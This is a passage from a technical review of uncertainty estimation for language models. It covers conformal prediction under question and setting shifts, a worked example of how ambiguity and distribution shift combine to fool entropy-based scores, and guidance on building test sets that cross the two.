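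The finding by Yax and colleagues may explain the successes. The methods that transfer from mathematics to facts may be measuring output consistency. If so, they would still assign high confidence to errors that the model repeats. Good average calibration on a new subject can't show whether this happens, so a tester would have to separately check the questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

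### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The guarantee holds regardless of how good the model is.

The split version, for a multiple-choice question, works as follows:

1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which is high when the model finds the right answer surprising. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the right answer.
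3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the scores from low to high and take as the threshold the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, compute the same score for every option and return all those at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the acceptable miss rate is 20 percent. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.60, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives the options of a new question probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains only the first. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.42, 0.07 and 0.03, it contains the first two.

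The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. The right answer to the new question also has a score, though it is not yet known. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, this score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the order. It has an 80 percent chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right answer. With a miss rate of 5 percent, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set includes every option. A 95 percent guarantee is therefore useful only with at least 19 calibration questions.

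This argument assumes that the ten questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition. Even then, the guarantee is an average over questions, so a system can cover 90 percent of all questions but a much smaller share of those about medicine. A poor model also satisfies the guarantee, but with larger sets.

### Reweighting for a known change in the questions

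If the mix of questions changes in a known way, the calibration scores can be reweighted to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration question a weight r(x), which is how common such a question is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration source. The method also weights the new question and, because its score is unknown, treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total.

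Suppose the three highest scores in the example above belong to medical questions and the other six to general ones. Medical questions make up a third of the calibration source but two-thirds of the questions in use. A medical question then has weight (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and a general one (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. If the new question is medical, the total weight is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11.

| Score | Subject | Weight | Accumulated share |
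|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.40 (six questions) | General | 0.5 each | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | Medical | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | Medical | 2 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | Medical | 2 | 0.82 |
| New question (infinite) | Medical | 2 | 1 |

The share first reaches 0.8 at a score of 0.90, so the set now includes every option with a probability of at least 0.10. For the question with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set grows from one option to three. The larger set is needed to keep the 80 percent guarantee on a harder mix of questions.

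According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), this method requires that the right answers to a given question follow the same distribution as before, and that the weights be known or well approximated. The first requirement rules out questions whose answers have changed, such as who heads a government after an election. Reweighting old calibration questions cannot reveal that their recorded answers are out of date.

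The second requirement is difficult to meet with free text. Training a classifier to distinguish calibration questions from those in use provides a way to estimate the weights without new labels. With equal numbers of each, the weight is the classifier's probability that a question comes from use, divided by the probability that it comes from calibration. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, point out that these estimates are unreliable for long, varied prompts and can become extreme. If the new question in the example had a weight of 20, the nine calibration questions would hold only 9/29, or 31 percent, of the total weight. The threshold would be infinite, so the set would contain every option, which would satisfy the guarantee but give the user no information.

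Their version computes the weights from prompt embeddings and replaces the new question's weight with a limit, by default the largest weight among the calibration questions. In the example, that limit is 2, which brings the threshold back to 0.90. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, their version gave more reliable coverage across subjects than standard conformal prediction, which tended to cover too little.

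A threshold from the wrong source can also be too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies systems that answer only when a related method can certify a low error rate. With a threshold from MMLU-Pro, the method could not certify any answers from the Qwen and Gemma models on ARC Challenge, another multiple-choice test, without labelled examples from that test. In transfers between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of open questions, all four strategies tested failed to certify any answers, even with labelled examples from the new dataset.

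### Changing the model's settings

Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines two changes that operators make for practical reasons after calibration. One is quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The other is changing the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. Both change the nonconformity scores, so the calibration scores and new scores no longer come from the same distribution.

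In their extreme counterexample, every calibration score is 0 and every score in use is 1, so the threshold is 0 and the set never contains the right answer. Lowering the temperature can cause a milder version of this problem. If each option is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The earlier threshold admits options with a probability of at least 0.40, so the second option drops out of the set even though the model and the question are unchanged.

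The audit covered eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters, four datasets and twelve settings (three levels of quantization at four temperatures). The table shows average coverage across the eight models when the target was 0.90 and the deployed model used 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5.

| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the other 11 settings | Worst of the other 11 |
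|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

A system designed to include the right answer 90% of the time could end up including it only about half the time on MMLU-Pro. On a fourth dataset, MobileActions, coverage stayed within a few percentage points of the target on average, but in the worst setting it was still below the target for six of the eight models.

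The damage is hard to predict. Some mismatches had little effect, and others produced larger sets than necessary. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all the temperatures at which a 4-bit model might run, the worst calibration setting gave one model a coverage of 0.890 on DBpedia-14 and another only 0.220. They conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the problem alone. Their averages don't quite establish this, because even when the deployed model's temperature or quantization was fixed, both still varied across the calibration settings. The evidence that low temperature is the main danger is stronger, since the results at a temperature of 0.5 were nearly the same at every quantization level.

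If an operator knows which settings the deployed model will use, calibrating with those settings restores the guarantee. If the settings may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each possible setting and using the highest threshold. The resulting set always contains the one that the correct threshold would have produced, so its coverage is at least as high. The method brought coverage back to the target in nearly all cases, but made the sets larger. It protects only against settings on the operator's list, and only if the questions have not shifted.

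## Working out what fails when ambiguity and shift occur together

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to name one member of a little-known four-member band. The question is ambiguous because it has four right answers, and it involves distribution shift because the model has probably read very little about the band. No language-model study appears to have varied ambiguity and shift together, so claims about their combined effect are inferences from arithmetic, from theorems about one condition at a time, and from experiments on image classifiers.

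### Four questions about two bands

The table compares the little-known band with the Beatles. Each question has four possible answers, one for each member. When all four are correct, p* gives each a probability of 0.25.

| Case | Question | Right answers | Model's p | Entropy of p | Error, KL(p* \|\| p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Which of the four Beatles sings "Yellow Submarine"? | One | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
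| B | Name one of the four Beatles. | Four | 0.25 each | 1.39 | 0 |
| C | Which member of the little-known band plays bass? | One | 0.25 each | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| D | Name one member of the little-known band. | Four | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.29 | 1.56 |

In case D the model has mostly read about the singer, so it names the singer 94 percent of the time. Its error is

0.25 ln(0.25/0.94) + 3 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.02) = −0.33 + 1.89 = 1.56

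This is the largest error of the four, yet its entropy is the same as in case A, where the model's answer is correct. The highest entropy is just as hard to interpret, because both a perfect distribution (B) and a pure guess (C) have it.

Entropy orders the two single-answer questions correctly, so a test limited to clear questions would give it a concordance of 1. All four questions form six pairs. Entropy orders one pair correctly and three wrongly, and ties on two. Counting each tie as half gives a concordance of 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than chance.

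Any member's name is a valid answer in case D, so p may be harmless there. The same p is harmful if the singer has left and the user asks for a current member. Three answers are then right, but the model still names the singer 94 percent of the time, so nearly all of its answers are wrong. The error rises to ln(0.333/0.02), or 2.81, while the entropy stays at 0.29.

The example shows what can happen, not how often. A model might spread its probability evenly over the unfamiliar band's members, making its error on the naming question zero. It might also be sure of the wrong bass player, which would give an error of 3.91 without any ambiguity. Still, there is some reason to expect the pattern in case D, because the instruction-trained models that Tomov and colleagues tested gave one answer nearly every time to most ambiguous questions, even though the test introduced no shift.

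Ambiguous questions also tend to be ones that models know less about. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that all five of their models were less accurate on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and TriviaQA than on the clear ones, even though any valid answer counted as right. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1-8B was right on 86 percent of the clear questions and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. If this holds more widely, ambiguity and unfamiliarity will occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated.

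### Which guarantees survive

For questions with one right answer, Tomov and colleagues proved that high entropy always means a large error and that low entropy usually means a small one. The high-entropy result does not depend on how good the model is, so it still holds under shift. In case C, the model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, so its error is log 4 whichever member plays bass.

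The low-entropy result holds only if the question has a single right answer and the model's average loss is low. Ambiguity violates the first condition, and shift can violate the second, because a low average loss on familiar questions does not imply a low average loss on new ones. If the entropy threshold is 0.325, as before, and 70 percent of questions fall below it, the guarantee falls to zero once the average loss reaches 1.61.

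| | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | High entropy means a large error, and low entropy usually means a small one | Neither holds |
| Unfamiliar questions | High entropy means a large error, but low entropy may guarantee nothing | Neither holds |

The bottom row is an inference, since shift does not appear in the theorem. The row also describes only what is guaranteed, and an estimator can still work without a guarantee. For example, entropy still separates case A from case C perfectly.

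The low-entropy guarantee fails under either ambiguity or shift, so fixing only one of them does not restore it. A chatbot could make the naming question clear by asking which instrument the user has in mind, but the guarantee would still require a low loss on questions about obscure bands. Further training on obscure bands would lower that loss, but the question "Name one member" would still have four right answers.

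Ambiguity also makes the second condition harder to check. Average loss is the cross-entropy, which includes the entropy of p*, so even a perfect model has a loss of 1.39 on questions like the one about the Beatles. A team that sees its loss rise therefore cannot tell whether the new questions are less familiar or more open.

With four equally right answers, low entropy even guarantees a large error. At an entropy of 0.325 or less, the three less likely answers, which should share 0.75, have at most 0.1 between them, so the error is at least

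0.25 ln(0.25/0.9) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.1) = 1.19

This bound holds for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Familiarity matters because a model that has seen a question's answers often enough could have learned the even split, as in case B.

### What each kind of estimator would return

The next table shows several scores applied to the four cases, assuming that a distance score rates both questions about the Beatles as familiar and both about the other band as unfamiliar.

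| Score | A | B | C | D | Concordance with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of p | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| −log p of the likeliest answer | 0.06 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Distance from familiar data | Near | Near | Far | Far | 0.83 |
| Average of entropy rank and distance rank | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Middle | 0.58 |

Scores based on agreement among samples show the same pattern as the entropy row. In case D, there is a 54 percent chance (0.94 to the tenth power) that all ten samples name the singer, which makes discrete semantic entropy zero. More samples would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same p.

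Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tracks accuracy near the training data but output consistency farther away. A probe trained on questions about famous bands would give a confidence of about 0.94 in case A, matching the model's accuracy. On the little-known band, its confidence would instead track consistency, which is 1 − 0.29/1.39 = 0.79 in case D and zero in case C. The probe would therefore flag the guess about the bass player in case C and accept the answer in case D, which has the larger error. This too is an inference, because Yax and colleagues tested only questions with one right answer.

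High stated confidence would be correct in case D, but the model's stated confidence would probably also be high if the singer had left and the model did not know.

**Distance from familiar data.** Distance does best in the table only because the example puts both large errors on unfamiliar questions. If the model had always named the same Beatle in case B, its error would have been 1.56 even though the question is close to familiar data. Distance also gives cases C and D the same score, although the user needs the system to look up the bass player in one and would accept any name in the other.

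Combining a measure of unfamiliarity with a measure of ambiguity can hide which of the two is high. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) describes a hybrid that ranks inputs by Mahalanobis distance, to capture unfamiliarity, and by the probability of the predicted class, to capture ambiguity, and then combines the two ranks. With equal weights, the harmless naming question about the Beatles, which is familiar but has high entropy, ties in the middle with the one about the unfamiliar band, which has low entropy. If a system keeps the two scores separate, each of the four cases has its own combination.

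If the four models in an ensemble all favor the singer, their mutual information is zero and the ensemble does not detect case D. If each model favors a different member with probability 0.94, their mutual information is 1.09 on both questions about the little-known band. Yet the error of their average is zero on the naming question and 1.39 on the bass player question.

Suppose that conformal prediction, calibrated on single-answer questions, accepts every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. In case B each of the four right answers has a probability of 0.25, so the method returns an empty set, as it does in case C. In case D it returns only the singer, which looks just like the confident, correct result in case A.

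Recalibrating on familiar questions with several answers could lower the cut-off to 0.25. The sets for B and C would then contain all four names, but the set for D would still contain only the singer. The cut-off would have to fall to 0.02 to include the other three members, and it would then also admit every wrong answer in case A. A single cut-off on p cannot give the right set in both A and D, because p is the same in both.

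### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar clothes

Image researchers have tested the idea of keeping two scores. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes deliberately ambiguous ones, such as a shape that could plausibly be either of two digits. They used pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST as unfamiliar inputs.

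Their method uses one network and reads two quantities from it. After training, it fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the network's features, the numbers that represent each image just before classification. The density of a new image's features z is

q(z) = Σ q(z | y) q(y)

where the sum runs over the classes y. A low density means that the image is unlike the training data, and the system should then trust neither the classification nor its entropy. If the density is high, the entropy shows whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

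Each score detected only one of the two conditions. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but on clothes it ranged from low to high. Density separated clothes from digits, but clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities.

Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why the entropy of a single network is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction has the same entropy on an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one. That entropy is the sum of the members' average entropy and the mutual information, so if mutual information is higher on the unfamiliar input, the average entropy must be lower there. At least one member therefore has lower entropy on the unfamiliar input than on the ambiguous one. A developer who deploys a single network cannot know in advance whether it is such a member.

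Confusing ambiguity with shift lowered accuracy in an experiment on active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues used a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The model reached 70 percent accuracy after 240 labelled examples when it selected them by density. When it used entropy instead, accuracy peaked at 50 percent because it kept selecting ambiguous digits, from which it learned little.

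A system using the density rule would treat both answers about the little-known band as unreliable, including the confident one in case D. This works only if the network's features distinguish the band from familiar ones. Networks can map new inputs onto the features of familiar ones, a problem known as feature collapse. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues used networks with connections that skip layers and applied spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Even so, success varied with the task. When the network was trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), density had an AUROC of 0.98 for detecting photographs of house numbers. When the network was trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, density had an AUROC of only 0.59 for detecting objects from outside the training categories, though this was still better than entropy,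 which was at chance.

None of these tests includes an input that is both ambiguous and unfamiliar. One reason is that Mukhoti and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty only for inputs that the training distribution could produce. A picture of a shoe has no right answer among the ten digits, so there is no p* from which to measure its ambiguity. But "Name one member" has four right answers whether or not the model has read about the band, so case D is well defined for a language model.

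### The disentanglement benchmark

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested on a larger scale whether any method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Their benchmark, whose code is released as "untangle", covers 19 methods and 13 tasks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They measured ambiguity by how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label. They created shift by corrupting images enough to lower accuracy by 27 percent, then checked how well each uncertainty score distinguished corrupted images from clean ones.

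This study found the high correlations mentioned earlier between aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which were at least 0.78 on ImageNet. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training examples of ambiguous kinds of image. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Ambiguity and unfamiliarity are therefore correlated in these data, but much less strongly than the estimates imply.

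Using two scores from different sources worked better. Mahalanobis distance detected shift best and was uncorrelated with annotator disagreement. Its rank correlation with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15, and Mucsányi and colleagues suggest pairing scores like these as a promising way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. However, the Mahalanobis method was trained on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength. The ordinary classifier's uncertainty tracked annotator disagreement only moderately well, as nearly all methods had correlations with disagreement between 0.37 and 0.46.

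Deep Deterministic Uncertainty did well in its own paper but was the worst of the 18 methods at detecting shift on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.675. A density score can miss a particular shift even when the argument for using density is sound. This is the main weakness of relying on a distance score to detect case D in a language model.

The benchmark also gives some reason for optimism about shift alone. As the corruption of ImageNet pictures increased, accuracy fell below 25 percent, but nearly all the scores separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. On CIFAR-10, this separation got worse as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's wider range of training images may explain the difference. Language models also train on very broad data, but the image results are a limited guide to their behavior, since the methods ranked in a substantially different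 order on the two image datasets for nine of the 13 tasks.

Mucsányi and colleagues report results for ambiguity and for shift, but not for ambiguous images under shift. They could make that comparison with their existing data, because they corrupted images from the same ImageNet validation set that the annotators had labelled. However, a strong enough blur can make a clear image ambiguous to people too, so the annotators' labels for the original image might no longer describe p*.

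*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) applies a similar pair of scores to facial expressions. The average aleatoric score rose from 0.245 to 0.555 on 81 images whose emotion was unclear, and the average epistemic score rose from 0.104 to 0.232 on 176 images that did not show a face. Again, the ambiguous images and the shifted images were separate sets.

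The same paper shows that a more realistic shift can go unnoticed. On faces from a second dataset, the classifier was about 71 percent accurate, but the epistemic score distinguished those faces from the original ones with an AUROC of only 0.538. The paper describes this as desirable because the change between datasets was mild and the score did not respond excessively. But someone using the score to decide which answers to trust would have had almost no indication that the faces came from a new source.

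### Language-model studies that come close

The nearest language-model experiment is by Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means that the model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Chung and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from WordNet, a database of word meanings, with either one or two right answers out of four. They then changed the prompts in three ways:

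- To vary ambiguity, they asked questions with two right answers and changed the proportion of one-answer and two-answer questions among the examples.
- To add noise, which they also count as aleatoric, they gave some of the examples wrong labels.
- To create shift, they reworded the final question and inserted special characters, without changing its meaning.

Chung and colleagues introduced ambiguity and shift in separate tasks because they wanted one kind of uncertainty to rise while the other stayed constant. Their design therefore has no condition in which both should rise. It can show whether an estimator confuses ambiguity with shift, but not whether it detects shift in a question that is already ambiguous. The shift is also mild compared with asking about an unfamiliar band, because rewording a question does not remove the facts that the model needs to answer it.

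Their preliminary experiments on simple synthetic classification tasks suggest that a single change can affect both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate. In large models, extra right answers and wrong labels mainly raised the aleatoric estimate, while unusual queries mainly raised the epistemic one. In small models, every change affected both estimates. Teams using small models should therefore be cautious about attributing a rise in one estimate to a single cause.

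Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, come closer in their aims. They argue that ambiguity and sensitivity to small changes in wording lead to the same failure, in which a model's uncertainty is too low for how unstable its answers are. Their score is

SUA(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

where S is the average change in the model's answer distribution when someone rewords the question, H is its entropy, and λ sets their relative weight. The system abstains when the score is above a threshold.

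This study also tests ambiguity and shift separately. It uses ambiguous inputs in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and new domains in topic classification. It reports that the score predicts errors better than entropy or agreement does on all three tasks. However, it names neither the language model nor the datasets, so nobody can check or repeat the results.

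The proof of the central theorem, that the score limits the risk under the worst rewording, is also flawed. It starts from an upper bound and twice replaces a term with a smaller one, first the largest change under rewording with the average change, and then one entropy term with another. The resulting expression may no longer be an upper bound, so the stated result does not follow.

In the example of the two bands, suppose the model names the singer however the user words the question. S is then zero and, with λ = 1, the score is −0.29, the same as in case A, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Hiremath and Hiremath recognize that a model can settle on one of several valid answers without being sensitive to wording, and they propose a separate measure of ambiguity for this situation. That measure is the entropy of the model's answers to the original or reworded question, so it is also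 low if the model keeps naming the singer. The score would help only if unfamiliarity made the model's answers change with the wording.

By the definitions used here, Wang and colleagues' experiment tests shift alone, because they did not vary the number of right answers. They describe it as a test of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, treating errors on two ordinary reading-comprehension datasets as aleatoric and errors on questions about invented organisms as epistemic.

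They conclude that token probabilities work best on familiar questions and density scores on unfamiliar ones, which would support using distance to catch case D. But the evidence depends heavily on who graded the answers. When the language model Gemma graded answers about the invented organisms, Mahalanobis distance had the highest prediction rejection ratio of the twelve estimators (0.41), and mean token entropy scored −0.13. When people graded a sample of answers, mean token entropy came first with 0.71, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.33, better than only one other estimator. The experiment also covers only one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, so it is weak support for preferring distance scores on unfamiliar questions.

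Khallaf and Sharoff tested their estimators, including the hybrid of distance and class probability, under a more natural shift. They trained a multilingual classifier to label passages as simple or complex, then applied it to encyclopedia articles and news, some of it in languages absent from the training data. The classifier's macro F1 score, an average over the two classes, fell from 0.83 to 0.68 on the articles and 0.67 on the news. Uncertainty estimates from class probabilities became less reliable under the shift, while those based on Monte Carlo dropout were less affected.

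When Khallaf and Sharoff converted a scale of reading levels into two classes, simple and complex, they left out B2, the level between them. This probably removed many of the passages readers would disagree on, which could have shown how the hybrid treats borderline texts from a new source.

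## Building a test set that crosses ambiguity with shift

A crossed design varies ambiguity and shift separately and tests every combination. In the two-band example, a study that asked clear questions about both bands but open questions only about the Beatles would cover cases A, B and C. It would leave out case D, where the model's error was largest and its entropy was low.

A team can build a test set that crosses ambiguity with shift in six steps: define the intended use, set the levels of ambiguity, set the levels of shift, write questions for every combination of the two, obtain reference answers, and grade the model's answers. Wang and colleagues' study shows why ambiguity needs its own levels.

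### A test that varies only familiarity

Wang and colleagues used two familiar reading tests, CoQA and bAbIQA, for aleatoric uncertainty, and ALCUNA, the set of questions about invented organisms, for epistemic uncertainty. They reasoned that the model should be able to answer the familiar questions, so its mistakes on them would come from randomness in how it generates text.

Neither choice controls the number of right answers. A typical bAbIQA passage describes people walking between rooms and then asks where Sandra is. She is in one room, so H(p*) is zero and any spread in the model's answers is epistemic. Yin, Huang and Wan (2023) note that some *ALCUNA* questions, such as those about where an organism lives, have more than one right answer. The comparison therefore sets familiar questions against unfamiliar ones without measuring ambiguity in either group.

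The three datasets differ in task as well as familiarity. In CoQA and bAbIQA, the prompt includes the passage that contains the answer. Yin and colleagues likewise put the invented organism's facts in the prompt, but the ALCUNA prompt that Wang and colleagues print has only the question and one worked example. The model cannot know the latitude of an imaginary animal's habitat, so the prompt allows "I don't know", and that reply gets the best grade. An estimator's rank on ALCUNA depends partly on how it scores refusals, which the other two prompts don't invite.

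Wang and colleagues cautiously conclude that no estimator was best throughout, despite the contrast between token probabilities and density scores, and that measures of agreement worked acceptably on both kinds of data. P(True) ranked higher on ALCUNA than on the familiar data, but they do not consider it effective. They acknowledge having only one unfamiliar dataset and plan to repeat the work with a newer model. Their conclusions are reasonable for the three datasets, but they do not establish that density scores detect epistemic uncertainty and token probabilities detect aleatoric uncertainty. Testing that would require familiar questions with several right answers and unfamiliar questions with one.

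### Define the use and the levels of ambiguity

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers staff questions about medicines. The team chose its uncertainty threshold using questions about diabetes, and the eye clinic now wants to use it too. Right-or-wrong grading is enough when a nurse asks for an example of a glaucoma drug, because the nurse needs only one valid answer. But a pharmacist who asks how prescriptions divide among the drug classes needs probabilities, so the test needs a p* for each question. The team should also fix the model, prompt and temperature at this stage, and decide whether the chatbot may ask clarifying questions. If it may neither ask for clarification nor decline to answer, every underspecified question will produce an error, regardless of what information the model has learned.

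Each question's level of ambiguity should be determined from the question itself, before any model answers it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead sorts its examples into thirds by an aleatoric estimate computed from the model's own answers, which in practice resembles semantic entropy. In a test that crosses ambiguity with shift, a clear question would then count as ambiguous whenever the model's guesses varied. Semantic entropy would also appear to detect ambiguity very well, but only because a similar measure had defined the ambiguity levels.

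Definitions based on the model's state have a similar problem. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the four combinations of high and low for two kinds of uncertainty, and describes the case where both are high as a model that "lacks domain knowledge and produces uncertain predictions". A model guessing who plays bass in the little-known band fits that description, but the question has one right answer and should be classed as unambiguous.

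In practice, the test set needs at least three forms of question: single-answer questions, multi-answer questions that accept any valid answer, and underspecified questions. *Why Don't You Know?* creates the underspecified version by removing words from the single-answer one, so that restoring them leaves exactly one right answer. Removing words from a multi-answer question, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", would produce a question with both kinds of ambiguity. The paper's annotators also checked that no reading was clearly more likely than the others, and rejected questions that had become generic, such as "Who said this?"

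A team that has p* for its questions can define finer levels of ambiguity using the effective number of answers, exp(H(p*)). This number is 3.0 for the components of the fire triangle and 1.9 for the princesses in *Frozen*.

### Four ways to create shift

The easiest way is to hold out whole topics. Yax and colleagues drew 10,000 random splits of the subjects in each dataset and kept the one that minimized

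|f − 0.9| + average over models of |accuracy on training subjects − accuracy on test subjects|

where f is the share of questions on the training side. For the medical questions, the average gap in accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points. For MMLU-Pro it was about 3, and one model, phi-4, had an accuracy of 61 percent on the training subjects and 68 percent on the test subjects in the four-option version. A team should therefore check the gap for its own model.

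Splitting data by topic label can leave held-out topics in the training set. The training side of the medical split included the categories "medicine" and "unknown", which may well contain questions about held-out subjects such as eye or skin disease. A topic can also be new to the estimator but familiar to the language model, which was probably trained on plenty of ophthalmology text. A topic split is a good test of whether a probe or threshold transfers, but a weaker test of what happens when the model lacks knowledge.

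Questions about events that happened after a language model was trained are new to the model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) takes questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and keeps those with outcomes after the models' training. The models can't have memorized the answers, but the outcomes depend partly on chance. Ambiguity therefore rises together with shift, because several outcomes were possible before the event and the record shows only the one that happened.

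Settled facts avoid this problem. A team could ask who won gold in an individual Olympic event, or ask for any one medallist, and then ask the same two questions about Games held after the model's training. Barring ties, the first question always has one right answer and the second always has three. However, Yin and colleagues point out that collecting the latest news is laborious and that nobody knows how long it will stay new, since the next model may train on it.

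Invented entities stay new for longer if developers keep them out of training data. Yin and colleagues invent organisms by starting from a real one in the Encyclopedia of Life, an online database of species. They keep some of its properties, drop others, borrow some from related species and alter the rest. The Alcuna, for example, combines the names and properties of the alpaca and the vicuña. The dataset has 84,351 questions about 3,554 such organisms. Models confused an invented organism with its real parent slightly more often when the two names differed by one letter than when the new name was a random string, so the naming rule should be the same at every level of ambiguity.

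Test builders must also check that the entities are unknown. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) searched the web for each made-up name, a step worth copying. It then removed the five entities that the model misclassified as real or unreal. Four of these were made-up entities that the model rated at least as likely to be real as not. That filter suits a study of how to change a model's beliefs, but an uncertainty test needs such cases because they are likely to produce confident errors.

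Invented entities are hard to cross with ambiguity. If the prompt leaves out the facts about an invented organism such as the Alcuna, nobody can know where it lives, whether the hidden record lists one place or three. If the prompt includes the facts, they determine the right answers, but the model only has to read them from the prompt. A fair comparison would then use real organisms whose facts also appear in the prompt.

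Embedding distance can measure how far a question has shifted. Yax and colleagues used the average cosine distance to the 100 nearest training questions, and the same measure works equally well with calibration questions. It can also reveal that a supposedly new question has a near-duplicate in the calibration set. However, distance depends on wording. Even the four-option and ten-option versions of the same question have slightly different embeddings, so the three forms of a question would have different distances despite sharing a subject. Measuring the distance once, on the single-answer version, and using it for all three forms keeps shift separate from ambiguity.

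For most teams, a topic split with a distance check is the best way to test a threshold or probe. Later-dated facts are better if the worry is that the model itself will lack knowledge.

### Fill every combination and remove confounds

Some designs cannot produce inputs that are both highly ambiguous and far from the training examples. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a synthetic classification task with inputs near to and far from the training examples. The task has a single input feature, x, and the classes overlap most at x = 0, which is near the training examples. At far inputs such as −15 and 15, one class is much more likely than the other, so no far input is highly ambiguous. A second feature would solve this by making the boundary a line that continues beyond the training examples. A point far along that line would be both unfamiliar and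 equally likely to belong to either class.

For language, the team fills the grid by writing every form of a question at each level of shift, in equal numbers. One model for this is the study of made-up entities, which crosses five types of entity with three classes (real, fictional and made-up) and puts nine or ten entities in each of the 15 cells. But equal numbers are not enough, because the cells may differ in other ways.

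Difficulty is the most common confound. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tunes a model on ARC-Easy and tests it on ARC-Challenge, among other datasets, so the questions become harder as well as less familiar. Matching the cells on the model's accuracy removes the difference in difficulty, but it may also remove part of the shift, because unfamiliarity is one reason the model gets questions wrong. A team that wants to predict performance in use should match on an outside measure, such as how many medical students answer correctly, and let the model's accuracy differ between cells.

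Questions with several correct answers are also easier to get right by guessing. A model that picks at random among ten drug classes is right 10 percent of the time if one is correct and 60 percent of the time if six are.

Answer length affects both the estimator and the grader. Long answers tend to have lower sequence probabilities, so this estimator scores them as more uncertain. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that ROUGE-L, an automatic grader that measures word overlap with a reference, gives short answers higher scores. Answer length was competitive with real uncertainty estimators under graders of this kind, but ranked last when language models did the grading. It is therefore useful to include answer length as a dummy estimator. If it performs well in some cell of the test, the apparent success of other estimators there may also come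 from length.

The number of answer options changes the range of the entropy scores. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with people on survey questions, which vary in their number of options, and measures calibration on MMLU, where every question has four. The maximum entropy is 1.39 nats with four options and 0.69 with two, so the raw values are not comparable.

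Finally, shift can change how many answers are right. A new drug approval adds an answer, and one branch of medicine may have more treatments than another. The team should recount the right answers at each level of shift and match the cells on that number, or on H(p*).

### Obtain reference answers

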